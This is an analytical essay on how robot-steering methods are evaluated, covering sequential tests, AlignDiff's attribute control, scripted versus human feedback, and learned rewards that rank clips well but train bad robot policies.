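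The test guarantees a bound on false positives, so if the new policy is no better, the test will declare it better at most 5% of the time. A policy declared better does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being better, because that chance also depends on how many of the tested policies are real improvements. Suppose researchers test 100 new policies, ten of which are better, and the test detects eight of those. It may also approve up to 4.5 of the other 90 on average, so about a third of its approvals could be wrong. Snyder and colleagues word their main theorem as the probability that the null hypothesis is true after the test has rejected it, but their proof establishes the bound on false positives.

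### The Toyota arm data

Snyder and colleagues applied both tests to recorded trials from a Toyota Research Institute study that compared robot-arm policies first trained on many tasks with policies trained from scratch on one task. Each policy had up to 200 simulated trials per task. The graded score divided each task into equally weighted subtasks and had six to eight possible values. The table gives the number of trials per policy before each test reached a verdict.

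| Simulated task | Pass/fail, STEP | Pass/fail, N-SCORE | Partial credit, N-SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DumpVegetables | 154 | undecided | 38 |
| PutContainer | 169 | undecided | 33 |
| PutFruit | 40 | 46 | 10 |
| SeparateFruit | 77 | 98 | 18 |
| TurnUpsideDown | undecided | undecided | undecided |

With partial credit, the four tasks that reached a verdict took about a quarter as many trials as with pass/fail scores, or fewer. The reduction comes from the score, not the test, because N-SCORE was slower than STEP when both received the same pass/fail results. On TurnUpsideDown, neither score led to a verdict within 200 trials. Counting that task at its maximum, the two policies together took 1,280 trials with pass/fail scores and 598 with partial credit, out of a possible 2,000.

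Savings on the real robot were similar but smaller. Each policy had up to 50 trials on each of five tasks. Two comparisons reached a verdict with STEP, which used passes and failures. Those two and two more reached a verdict with N-SCORE, which used partial credit. Out of a possible 500 trials, STEP used 376 and N-SCORE used 286.

A partial-credit verdict, however, shows only that one policy completes more of the task on average, and that policy can still finish the whole task less often. A steering study that scored each trial by its distance from the target would have the same problem, because a method that always narrowly missed could beat one that usually succeeded but sometimes failed badly. Researchers would have to decide before the experiment whether "better" means succeeding more often or landing closer to the target on average.

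Trials can also get a graded score based on feedback. With a budget of 500, a trial could score $1 - f/500$ if it succeeds after $f$ pieces of feedback, and 0 if it fails. On the lane change, the language version of the global-ranking method would score 0.32 higher than the baseline on average. With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, the evidence would take about 22 trials to reach 20, close to the number that Guan and colleagues ran. For the two versions of the global-ranking method, which differ by about one correction and one failure in 20 trials, the evidence would hardly change.

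Both sequential tests assume that trials are independent and take place under the same conditions. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of factory tasks, does not reset the robot's surroundings between jobs, so each job depends on what the earlier ones left behind. It warns that treating jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty, including in sequential tests, and proposes counting whole runs instead.

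In a steering experiment, the trained reward corresponds to the run. Two hundred trials with one reward per method can show which of the two rewards is better, but to compare the methods, builders would have to train several rewards with each. A sequential test could then treat each new pair of rewards, one from each method, as one trial, scored by the share of targets each reward reaches.

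## Walking robots: automatic scores against human judgement

More trials and training runs make a success rate more precise, but they cannot show whether a program's criterion for a soft walk matches human judgement. In the four-task experiment, a script gave the feedback and a formula determined which trials had succeeded. In two studies of simulated walking robots, people did part of this work, judging the finished behaviour in the first study and giving the training feedback in the second.

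### How AlignDiff steers a robot

*AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) steered a one-legged hopper, the two-legged walker and a three-dimensional humanoid. The user sets a strength from 0 to 1 for each attribute and can leave out any that don't matter. The hopper's attributes are speed and jump height. The walker's are speed, torso height, stride length, a preference for one leg, and "humanness", which is how closely its movement resembles a person's. The humanoid's are speed, head height and humanness.

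Crowd workers compared 4,000 pairs of three-second clips for each robot. For every attribute, they judged which clip showed more of it or whether the two were equal. Dong and colleagues used the answers to train a strength model, a network that scores a whole clip on each attribute. The training formula is a version of Bradley–Terry, as in the global-ranking method. They then labelled the full dataset of movements with the strength model and used those labels to train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a short movement plan with the requested strengths.

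The system generates several plans from the robot's current state, and the strength model scores them. The robot carries out the first action of the plan whose score is closest to the target, and the cycle repeats. The system doesn't need retraining for a new target.

Dong and colleagues trained a second version of the system on scripted labels, which a program generated by comparing physical quantities in the simulator. The program cannot label humanness because no quantity in the simulator measures it.

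### A success rate at every tolerance

In each trial, a program picks a starting state and a target, runs the robot, and averages the error over the requested attributes. Let $K_i$ be the set of attributes requested in trial $i$ and $\hat m_k$ the strength model's score for attribute $k$. Then

$$e_i = \frac{1}{|K_i|}\sum_{k \in K_i} |\hat m_k(\tau_i) - g_{ik}|, \qquad F(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[e_i \le \varepsilon].$$

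$F(\varepsilon)$ is the share of trials with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, so each point on the curve is a success rate at one tolerance. Dong and colleagues score a method by the area the curve encloses, where larger is better, so nobody has to choose a single tolerance. But averaging the error across attributes is more lenient than the earlier success rule, because a small error in one attribute can offset a large error in another. Errors of 0.02 in speed and 0.18 in stride length average 0.10, which would pass at a tolerance of 0.10 even though the stride is far off.

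The reported areas were probably calculated on the logarithmic scale that Dong and colleagues use for their plots. If the thresholds were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the area would equal one minus the average error. About 90% of the hopper's trials had an error below 0.1, so its area would be at least 0.81, but the reported area is 0.628. A logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 roughly fits that figure. On that scale, halving every error adds about 0.15 to the area.

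A robot that ignored its instructions would still score well above zero. If it always moved at strength 0.5 and the targets were spread evenly, its area on this scale would be about 0.36 with one requested attribute and 0.33 with two.

The program passes the target to the system as numbers, so these trials involve no corrections and the study has no average feedback. Users can also steer AlignDiff with sentences such as "Please move faster." The system matches the sentence to an attribute and a direction, then moves the target halfway to 1 for an increase or halves it for a decrease.

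This rule keeps no record of earlier answers, unlike the binary search in the global-ranking method. Suppose a user wants a speed of 0.6 and the robot starts at 0.5. "Faster" raises the target to 0.75, "slower" lowers it to 0.375, and "faster" raises it to about 0.69. The target then alternates between values near one third and two thirds. With a tolerance of 0.05, the trial would never succeed, even if the robot followed each target exactly.

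### People put the clips in order

For the human test, Dong and colleagues set one attribute to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and recorded five seconds of movement at each strength. They shuffled the three clips and asked people to say which was which. In all, 424 people filled in 2,160 questionnaires. The table gives AlignDiff's results on both tests.

| Robot | Area, scripted labels | Area, human labels | Correct order, scripted labels | Correct order, human labels |
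|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.628 | 0.485 | 85% | 95% |
| Walker | 0.621 | 0.597 | 70% | 94% |
| Humanoid | 0.327 | 0.313 | 66% | 66% |
| Average | 0.525 | 0.465 | 74% | 85% |

Three clips have six possible orders, so a random guess would be right about 17% of the time. Some comparison methods scored far below that. A policy that imitates the dataset scored 0.7% on the hopper with scripted labels and 0% with human labels. These scores are probably so low because evaluators could mark any clip "None" if they could not judge its strength. Someone who marks three identical hops "None" gets no credit, whereas a guess would sometimes be right. A score near zero therefore suggests that evaluators saw no usable difference between the clips. It does not necessarily mean that they saw the strengths in reverse.

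Dong and colleagues also checked the questionnaire for bias by comparing the accuracy of men and women, and of people with and without experience of AI. Neither difference was significant (p = 0.82 and p = 0.89), and they concluded that the questionnaire was unbiased and the results reliable.

A non-significant difference between male and female evaluators does not show that the two groups are equal. To show that they are nearly equal, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter and then rule out a difference of that size. Even perfect equality would not rule out a bias that everyone shares. For instance, the instructions told evaluators to judge speed by how fast the floor pattern moves, and if that cue were misleading, it would affect men and women alike.

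### Where the area and the ordering disagree

The version of AlignDiff with scripted labels does better on average area, but the version with human labels does better on human ordering, by 11 percentage points. If each version received about 270 questionnaires, as the totals suggest, that gap is more than three standard errors. This estimate overstates the certainty, because some people answered several questionnaires. The gain from human labels comes from the hopper and the walker, and the two versions are level on the humanoid.

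Dong and colleagues attribute the areas to noise in the human labels, since a script makes no mistakes, and the ordering to human intuition, which scripted labels lack. The instructions to the crowd workers suggest one form this intuition could take. Stride was defined as the greatest distance between the feet, but workers were told to choose the other clip if the walker was falling or shaking. A script that measured only this distance would give a high score to a walker whose legs slide apart as it falls.

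The two averages may not be comparable. The strength model that measures the error appears to be trained on the same labels as the system under test. If so, different models produced the scripted version's 0.525 and the human version's 0.465, and the gap could reflect differences between those models as much as differences between the robots.

The tests also measure different things. An ordering test needs only visible differences in the right direction, so it can miss errors that matter to a user who wants a particular walk. A walker that moved at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 when asked for 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would be ordered perfectly, despite errors of 0.2 at both ends. It would also pass if its stride changed whenever the user asked for more speed, because evaluators judge one attribute at a time.

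The humanoid shows the opposite problem. It evidently responds to requests, but its areas barely reflect this. People ordered its clips correctly in two thirds of questionnaires, four times the rate expected from guessing. Yet its areas of 0.33 and 0.31 are about what a robot that ignored every request would score, if the logarithmic scale assumed above is right.

Dong and colleagues treat humanness as an attribute that only people can judge, but *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026) computes human-likeness from joint measurements. The robot's hip and knee angles followed the human pattern closely at most walking speeds, with correlations typically above 0.8. But its left and right legs differed from each other more than a person's do, and it distributed mechanical work differently. Combining these measurements into a single humanness score requires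 weighting them, which people do without being able to state the weights.

### A grader that also chooses the behaviour

AlignDiff uses the same strength model to label the training data, pick the plan that the robot follows, and measure the final error. If the model scores a movement wrongly, the system may choose that movement because of the mistake and then get a good score for it.

Suppose plan $j$ has true strength $u_j$ and the model scores it as $u_j + \delta_j$, where $\delta_j$ is the model's mistake. For a target $g$, the system picks the plan with the smallest $|g - (u_j + \delta_j)|$. With enough varied plans, this measured error shrinks towards zero, but the model's mistake remains. The chosen plan's true strength is then about $g - \delta_j$, so its true error is about $|\delta_j|$.

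On pairs of walker clips not seen in training, the strength model agreed with people about 92% of the time for speed, 93% for torso height, 88% for humanness, and 82% to 83% for stride length and leg preference. Human labels are imperfect too. When three of the annotators labelled the same 100 pairs, all three gave the same answer on 84% of pairs for speed but only 72% for humanness.

The shared model gives AlignDiff an advantage over the methods it was compared with. All of them learned from the strength model's labels, but only AlignDiff uses the model before every action. This circularity makes the areas hard to trust as measures of accuracy. But people also ranked AlignDiff first on every robot, with both kinds of labels, so the circularity does not fully explain its lead.

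The four-task experiment has a milder version of the problem, because the same two speeds stood for the walker's softness in both the training data and the scripted user's answers. A success rate of 1.00 shows that the system learned to control those speeds, but a person who listened to the footsteps might still disagree that the walk was soft.

Studies outside robotics show that training against a grader can raise the grader's scores without pleasing people more. *DynSess* (2026) compares two ways of training a chatbot to play a character. Training on the chatbot's own fresh conversations scored higher than the other method in the automatic evaluation, 4.46 to 4.28, but people rated the two almost equally, at 3.35 and 3.37. In video generation, *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) uses a grader's scores only as supporting evidence when the same grader also provides the training reward, and relies on a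 separate human study for validation.

In a later robot study, *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) used language models to write reward programs for walking robots. A video model described where each trained robot's movement fell short of the request, and the language models used these descriptions to revise the reward. To keep feedback separate from scoring, three other video models scored the final behaviour after the search, with no information about which method had produced it. Sadikoglu and colleagues also measured which feet touched the ground together and asked people to compare clips.

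Accuracy and the video models' ratings often disagreed. A trot requires diagonally opposite legs to move together, and the accuracy measure includes leg coordination. One comparison method scored 0% for accuracy on the trot but received 3.94 out of 5 from the video models. For a sideways crab-like crawl, another method reached 65% accuracy against 48% for Sadikoglu and colleagues' method, but the video models rated Sadikoglu and colleagues' crawl much higher, at 4.44 to 2.72. People also preferred Sadikoglu and colleagues' method to the others combined on the three behaviours tested, in 51% to 63% of comparisons that had a clear winner, although 51% is barely a preference.

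Independent graders can also agree with people. *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026) found that a video model and human raters, judging generated videos of four-legged robots, ranked three versions of a system in the same order on all three qualities rated. With only three versions, however, two unrelated rankings of one quality would match by chance one time in six.

People also miss some errors. *The Quest for Generalizable Motion Generation* (2025) found that people were not very sensitive to feet floating slightly above the floor in generated human motion, an error that its automatic measure detects. For a robot that has to stand, the automatic measure would be more useful than human judgement.

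### Fifty people in place of the scripted user

AlignDiff's evaluators judged finished behaviour. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested the scripted user's other role, giving feedback. They trained the walker to stand, walk and run using comparisons of clips, much as the preference baseline learns. Each task had one fixed goal and no adjustable attributes.

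Training lasted 500,000 steps. Every 20,000 steps, from step 10,000 to step 190,000, the system chose new pairs of clips, and 50 people judged each pair. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal, or say they could not tell, and the majority answer became the label. In parallel runs, a script always preferred the clip with the higher total true reward for the task. Each reward was learned from 100 labels per round, or 1,000 in all.

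The experiment collected about 280,000 answers from 2,033 people across three tasks. At four seconds an answer, that is over 300 hours of work.

Metcalf and colleagues report normalised returns, where 1 means the walker collected as much true reward as one trained directly on that reward for the same number of steps. Each cell lists the result with human labels first, then the result with scripted labels.

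| Stage of training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round of feedback | 0.66, 0.54 | 0.87, 0.69 | 1.01, 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | 0.59, 0.60 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.40, 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.80, 0.91 | 0.53, 0.60 |

Human feedback gave better results than scripted feedback in the first round. The walker trained on the true reward had hardly learned anything by then either, so the 1.01 for running does not mean that the walker could run. Over the whole period of feedback, the two sources were about equal. After the last round, scripted feedback was ahead on all three tasks, by a wide margin on standing.

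Early on, most clips show a walker flailing about. People often rated two such clips as equal, but the script never did, because two reward totals are almost never identical. It always rated one useless movement above the other, even when the difference in reward was tiny. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the human ties led to a more sensible learned reward.

Scoring behaviour by total reward may also fail to reflect human judgement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier findings that preferences scripted from total reward over short clips do not match people's preferences. Regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible, predicts people's preferences better. A walker that recovers well from a stumble may collect little reward in a two-second clip, but a person can see that it did the right thing.

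### Feedback near the target

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people guide a policy less well as its behaviour approaches the target. Two nearly correct walks are hard for people to tell apart, while a script can always compare their total scores.

The paper's data support this only in part. On the walking task, human and scripted labels matched less often in the last two rounds, but on standing and running they matched slightly more often. Agreement among the 50 people also rose during training, when it should have fallen if the comparisons had become harder. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, went from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last.

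Flaws in the learned rewards could also explain the gap. It opened after feedback had stopped, while the walkers trained for another 310,000 steps on rewards that no longer changed. This gave them plenty of time to find and exploit any flaw. Metcalf and colleagues also say that the rewards learned from people generalised less well to new behaviour close to the target.

The grading favours the script as well, because the same true reward was used to produce the scripted labels and to score every walker. The human-trained walkers therefore lost points wherever people wanted something different. The "walk" that people taught was really a run, with both feet off the ground at once. The study did not have people judge the final behaviour, and in AlignDiff that kind of test favoured human labels.

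Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *DAPPER*. They showed five people a reference video of a four-legged robot with the right body height and tilt, alongside two other clips. Each person chose the clip closer to the reference or "Can't decide". All five answered the same 105 questions.

People could not decide in about 60% of cases when the two clips were almost equally far from the reference. When they did choose, they were right over 80% of the time. Everyone could decide on every question only when the distances differed by more than 0.4. The largest difference in the test was about 0.57.

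*CLARIFY* (2025) found the same pattern on three simulated tasks, including the walker's walking task. As the difference in true reward between two clips shrank, people skipped more questions and made more mistakes. Learning algorithms often choose pairs that people find hard to compare. One common method picks the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree most. On the walking task, people skipped almost half of those pairs and agreed with the true reward on only two thirds of the rest.

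A vision-language model used in place of human judges has the same difficulty. When Kadokawa and colleagues asked GPT-5 to compare pairs of clips from an ordinary preference learner, it gave no verdict on 47% of the pairs and was right on 62% of the rest. On pairs that their own method had chosen for being easy to judge, it gave no verdict on 24% and was right on 85% of the rest.

### What this means for feedback counts

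The scripted users in the four-task experiment never answer "can't decide", so the experiment probably undercounts the feedback the preference baseline needs. If 60% of the baseline's comparisons produced no label, each label would take 2.5 questions on average, and the 162 labels for a lane change would take about 400. This is an upper estimate, because early comparisons are easier.

Kadokawa and colleagues simulated the effect on a whole training run. Their scripted user answered "can't decide" whenever the difference was below a threshold, and the number of questions grew as they raised the threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, the ordinary preference learners failed to reach the target within 2,000 questions. The team's own method succeeded, but they say a satisfactory policy still takes hundreds of questions.

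Attribute corrections should suffer less, because the user judges each clip against the target instead of choosing between two clips. Suppose a user wants a body height of 45 centimetres and sees one clip at 37 and another at 53. Neither is closer, since both are 8 centimetres off, but the user can easily say that the first robot should stand taller and the second should crouch. Attribute methods may therefore have a larger advantage in average feedback with real people than with a script.

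Corrections become difficult once the behaviour is very close to the target. If an owner wants a softness of 0.60 from the global-ranking method, and the walker matches each requested strength exactly, the search shows 0.50, then 0.75, then 0.625. If the owner cannot see that the last walk is slightly too soft and asks for "softer", the lower bound moves up to 0.625. The search can then never reach 0.60, and every later answer brings it back towards 0.625.

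This mistake would not change the result at a tolerance of 0.05, because the walk at 0.625 had already succeeded, but the trial would fail at a tolerance of 0.02. Human error near the target should therefore lower success rates at 0.02 and leave those at 0.05 mostly unchanged.

A real owner might also accept the walk at 0.625, after two corrections. A script with the stricter tolerance would keep correcting and record more feedback than a person would give. For the global-ranking method, the average of about seven corrections in the stricter test probably overstates the human effort, while the success rate overstates the precision that people could reach.

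### Scripted labels in development

Metcalf and colleagues still consider scripted labels useful for developing methods and testing which parts of them matter. They expect conclusions from scripted experiments to carry over to people up to the last round of feedback, but not necessarily after it. They also found that results can be similar even when the labels often differ. In the first round, human and scripted labels agreed on only 58% of pairs for running, the task with the smallest difference in performance.

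Results on other tasks mostly support this view. Christiano and colleagues found that Atari agents trained on human labels usually did as well as agents trained on scripted labels, or slightly worse. They often matched agents trained on 40% fewer scripted labels. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) reports that labels from crowd workers were competitive with scripted labels in most of its simulated environments.

Walking may be an exception. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared scripted and human preferences on seven datasets. Using human preferences lowered the average score only from 78.6 to 75.5, but nearly all of the loss came from the two walker datasets, where scores fell from 108.1 to 90.8 and from 66.3 to 59.4. These scores also come from the true reward, so they have the same bias towards the script.

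Scripted labels can also change which algorithm looks best. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the comparison algorithms did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, while two others performed similarly with both. The paper warns against treating the two kinds of labels as interchangeable.

Tests with real people don't always show how typical users would respond, because the participants may be unusual. In *LEMUR* (2026), the researchers themselves gave the feedback for a simulated running robot, each giving 200 answers in under 30 minutes. They describe this as a test of feasibility, since they knew the task and the method, unlike a typical user.

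An easier improvement is to make the script less perfect. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the scripted users of *B-Pref*, which make errors and can also skip questions or declare ties. The script in *CLARIFY* skips a comparison when the two clips earn nearly the same reward.

A steering script could work the same way, accepting a walk when the remaining error was too small for people to notice and sometimes answering wrongly when the error was just above that threshold. Researchers would first have to measure the threshold with real people, for each attribute and each robot. Rerunning the four tasks would then take only computing time, and would show how much of the stricter test's success rate depends on a user who can see differences that people cannot.

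## Choosing an existing behaviour or training a new one on the learned reward

A more lifelike scripted user would change the corrections a steering system receives, but the outcome of a trial also depends on how the system turns its reward into behaviour. If an owner asks for softer steps, the system might choose the best match from many ready-made walks, or it might produce a new walk by training a policy to maximise the reward, which is a much harder test of the reward.

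### The pool behind the four-task results

In the four-task experiment, the preference baseline showed the user the highest-scoring rollout from a pool produced by existing policies. In one version of their paper, Guan and colleagues say they did the same in their own methods "for the purpose of experiment". So the success rates of all five methods come from picking rollouts rather than from training a policy on the learned reward.

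Guan and colleagues write in their summary that the user sees a trajectory that "optimizes the current reward", which most readers would take to mean training a new behaviour. The lane-change code that Ecosyste.ms lists is only a road environment, so it offers no independent check on how the program picked its rollouts.

Guan and colleagues argue for reusing existing skills because it reduces computation while the user waits and starts from motions that are already natural and plausible. They add that builders could in practice learn policies for these skills from the clips without labels, as other researchers have done for simulated characters.

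This is a reasonable way to build a product. An owner choosing a quiet walk doesn't need to watch the robot learn to stand. But the experiment used the original policies, which a builder might not have. A builder with only the clips, which record no actions, would first have to work out which actions produce those motions.

A success in this experiment means the pool contained a behaviour close to the target and the reward ranked it highest. A failure could mean the pool lacked such a behaviour or the reward ranked another one higher. For example, the walker's steps stopped getting longer, possibly because the pool contained no rollout with longer steps.

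The size of the pool also limits how precise the control can be. If rollouts are spread evenly over the combinations of buckets, a pool needs about three rollouts per combination to contain a match for 95% of targets. For two attributes, that is 75 to 300 rollouts in the first test and 1,900 to 30,000 in the stricter one. Guan and colleagues do not give the size of their pool, so some of the failures in the stricter test may come from gaps in the pool. They could check by calculating the share of targets for which the pool contained a rollout within the tolerance, which is the highest success rate a perfect reward could reach.

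### Why ranking a pool is easier

Let $R(\tau)$ be how well a behaviour suits the user and $\hat R(\tau)$ the learned reward, on the same scale. Choosing from a pool $\mathcal{P}$ and training a policy $\pi$ solve different problems:

$$\hat\tau = \arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{P}} \hat R(\tau), \qquad \hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[\hat R(\tau)\big].$$

Suppose that the learned reward is wrong by at most $\delta$ on every rollout in the pool, and let $\tau^*$ be the rollout that suits the user best. Then

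$$R(\hat\tau) \ \ge\ \hat R(\hat\tau) - \delta \ \ge\ \hat R(\tau^*) - \delta \ \ge\ R(\tau^*) - 2\delta.$$

The middle step holds because the program picked $\hat\tau$ for having the highest learned reward. The chosen rollout is therefore at most $2\delta$ worse for the user than the best one in the pool, however wrong the learned reward is about behaviours outside the pool. Training gives the same guarantee only if the error stays below $\delta$ on everything the body can do, including falling, spinning and lying still.

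In an invented example, an owner wants the quietest possible walk, and the network has learned to score each behaviour as 1 minus the landing speed of the feet. This reward passes the first test but fails the second.

| Behaviour | Landing speed (m/s) | Learned reward | Owner's rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stomping walk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Ordinary walk | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Careful walk | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6 |
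| Padding walk | 0.2 | 0.8 | 9 |
| Lying on the floor | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

If the pool holds the four walks, the reward orders all six pairs correctly and picks the padding walk. Every clip in the training data showed a robot walking, so the network could not have learned from the labels that walking matters. A policy trained on this reward can score higher than any walk by making the robot lie down, since its feet then never land. The policy would also pass a check on softness alone, because that check, like the reward, depends on landing speed.

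Choosing from a pool reduces this risk but does not remove it. If one rollout in 100 contains a fall that the reward wrongly scores highest, a pool of 100 sampled rollouts includes such a fall 63% of the time, and a pool of 500 almost always does. A larger pool covers more targets, but it is also more likely to contain a bad rollout that a flawed reward scores highest.

The chosen rollout may also be a lucky run. Suppose that a policy's softness averages 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, and the target is 0.60. One run might hit the target exactly and be selected, but if the robot runs the policy again, the walk will fall within 0.05 of the target only about 27% of the time. The owner will experience the later runs, so researchers should test those as well as the selected rollout.

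### AlignDiff's reward-trained baseline

One of Dong and colleagues' comparison methods does train a policy on a learned attribute reward. They describe it as an improved version of Guan and colleagues' approach. Because their strength model scores whole clips, they first used its scores to train a second network that gives a reward at each step, much as in the global-ranking method. They then trained a policy on this reward with the TD3BC algorithm, using only recorded data.

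The table compares the areas each method reached with scripted labels. The two imitation methods copy recorded actions for the requested attribute strengths and use no reward.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from the current state | 0.285 | 0.319 | 0.252 |
| Imitation from the recent history | 0.573 | 0.333 | 0.258 |
| Policy trained on the attribute reward | 0.408 | 0.445 | 0.258 |
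| AlignDiff | 0.628 | 0.621 | 0.327 |

The reward-trained policy scores well below AlignDiff on the hopper and the walker. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which they call myopic because it scores single steps and ignores the overall trajectory. This is partly fair, since a sum of scores for single steps cannot exactly represent an attribute such as stride length, which depends on the greatest distance between the feet over the clip. But the network learned from comparisons of whole clips, and TD3BC takes later rewards into account.

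The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because several other things changed with it. AlignDiff plans ahead with a large diffusion model, while the reward-trained policy is a small network that takes only the current state as input. AlignDiff also checks its plans with the model used to grade it, an advantage described earlier. TD3BC's objective also penalises departures from the recorded actions, so a poor result could come from the reward, that penalty, or errors in estimating future reward.

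The imitation methods show how much these other differences can matter. On the hopper, imitation from the recent history, which uses no reward, beat the reward-trained policy by 0.165, so a weak reward isn't needed to explain a gap of that size. On the walker, the reward-trained policy beat both imitation methods, which suggests that its reward contained useful information about the attributes.

Results with noisier data are also ambiguous. When Dong and colleagues added enough random movements to make up 20% of the walker's dataset, the reward-trained policy's area fell from 0.455 to 0.323, about the level of imitation from the current state. AlignDiff's area fell less, from 0.634 to 0.559. The reward-trained policy may have dropped more because the reward scored the random movements badly or because TD3BC learned badly from them.

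A cleaner experiment would choose among AlignDiff's candidate plans using the step-by-step reward instead of the strength model. If the chosen plans were good but a policy trained on the same reward was still poor, the reward's ranking would be good enough and the problem would be in the training. If the chosen plans were bad, the problem would be in the reward.

### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

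*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports an early systematic test of whether a reward that predicts preferences well also trains a good policy. The three simulated tasks were moving an arm's tip to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. In the main experiment, a script compared trajectories using each task's true reward, which ruled out human error. A network learned a reward from 52,326 comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trained a policy on that reward for a million steps.

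| Task | Correct on unseen comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The success rates were low because the learned reward was wrong, not because reinforcement learning had failed to optimise it. Tien and colleagues scored both policies with the learned reward, and the bad policy got the higher score on all three tasks. For reaching, it scored 45.0 and the good policy scored 3.4.

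In the feeding task, the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The two measures agree on most of the data because nearly every trajectory approached the mouth from the front, where 2 centimetres is better than 10 on either measure. Behind the head, the signed difference is negative, so −15 scores better than 0 although the spoon is farther from the mouth. The trained robot therefore moved the spoon towards the head and even past it. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward, so the robot folded its arm and spun.

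The reaching reward correctly ranked trajectories with a folded arm below successful ones. If Tien and colleagues had used it to choose from a pool of both kinds, they would probably have chosen a successful one, so the same reward could have had a high success rate in an experiment like the four-task one.

The network also saw less behaviour than the number of comparisons suggests. There were 52,326 comparisons, exactly the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form, so the network probably saw only a few hundred trajectories, each many times. They came from a trained policy with varying amounts of random action added, which is unlikely to produce sustained spinning. The global-ranking method has a similar limit, because it can generate any number of training triplets but draws them all from the same dataset.

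Tien and colleagues then looked for conditions that make the problem worse. In the reaching task, joint angles and velocities do not affect the true reward, and results improved drastically when they were removed from the network's input. Errors in the preferences also greatly worsened results, even though accuracy on unseen comparisons stayed high. Some rewards with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

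When the scripted user made one of these errors, skipping pairs in which both trajectories were bad, the policy did far worse than with perfect answers, even though accuracy was at least as high. A network trained without comparisons between bad behaviours has little chance to learn which are worse. A more realistic scripted user should therefore skip pairs that look alike, as people do, but not every pair that looks bad.

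Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for straying from the data used to train the reward, but performance became even worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well. They suggest that other penalties might work. The imitation penalty in TD3BC is one candidate, but Dong and colleagues did not test the policy without it.

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) recounts an example from *CoinRun*, a video game used in reinforcement learning research. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin, even though the reward is for the coin. Scoring the bad behaviour with the reward, as Tien and colleagues did, distinguishes this problem from a bad reward.

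### Feedback on the policy's own behaviour

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons while the policy trains, as Christiano and colleagues did. If the arm starts spinning, a person can see it and choose the other clip. Tien and colleagues expect such methods to help, though not when the reward network lacks information that the preferences depend on.

This gives the preference baseline an advantage in steering that average feedback does not measure. Its user can reject a robot that has fallen over by choosing a clip of one that hasn't. A user of the attribute methods can only ask for more or less softness or step size, and cannot use either correction to indicate that the robot should get up. Builders could add a button for "something is wrong", but they would also have to train the reward to respond to it.

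Some current systems update the reward using the policy's own runs, without asking people for new feedback. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) first learns from human preferences on earlier tasks. On a new task, it matches pairs of the policy's runs with similar pairs from those tasks and copies their labels, giving less weight to uncertain matches. Wang and colleagues report results as good as or better than those of methods trained on real human feedback. But the reward most needs correcting when the policy does something strange and new, and such behaviour is likely to have no good match in the earlier tasks, so its labels would carry little weight.

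### Side effects outside the list of attributes

A policy that reaches every requested strength can still do something else wrong. In another version of the feeding task, the reward network of Tien and colleagues had no information about the food. The robot brought the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate was 4%, compared with 97% when the network had full information. Many of the runs with spilled food could have passed a check on the distance between spoon and mouth.

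Each common side effect in steering needs its own measure:

| Side effect | How it can pass an attribute check | Measure that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | A robot on the floor has a low foot landing speed | Share of runs in which the torso drops below a set height or touches the floor |
| Collision | The lane-change attributes cover steering and the gap to one car at one moment | Contacts per run, and the smallest gap to any vehicle during the whole manoeuvre |
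| Unnatural gait | A limping or shaking walk can have the right speed and step size | Differences between the left and right legs, joint vibration, and ratings by people who don't know the method |
| Drift | The check leaves out attributes that the user did not mention | Change in every measured attribute between the first and last behaviour |

Human labellers can treat some of these problems as part of the attribute they are judging. For example, Dong and colleagues set a rule on falling and shaking for judging stride and humanness. They set no such rule for speed or torso height, so a robot that lurches forward before falling could still count as fast.

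Drift is harder to judge because users leave attributes unmentioned for different reasons. If an AlignDiff user sets only the speed because torso height doesn't matter, the error should cover only speed, and it does. But an owner who asks only for a slower walk may not mention height because it is already right, and would be annoyed if the robot started to crouch. In the four-task experiment, a softer walk with the wrong step size fails, but a change in torso height wouldn't cause a failure because height isn't on the walker's list of attributes.

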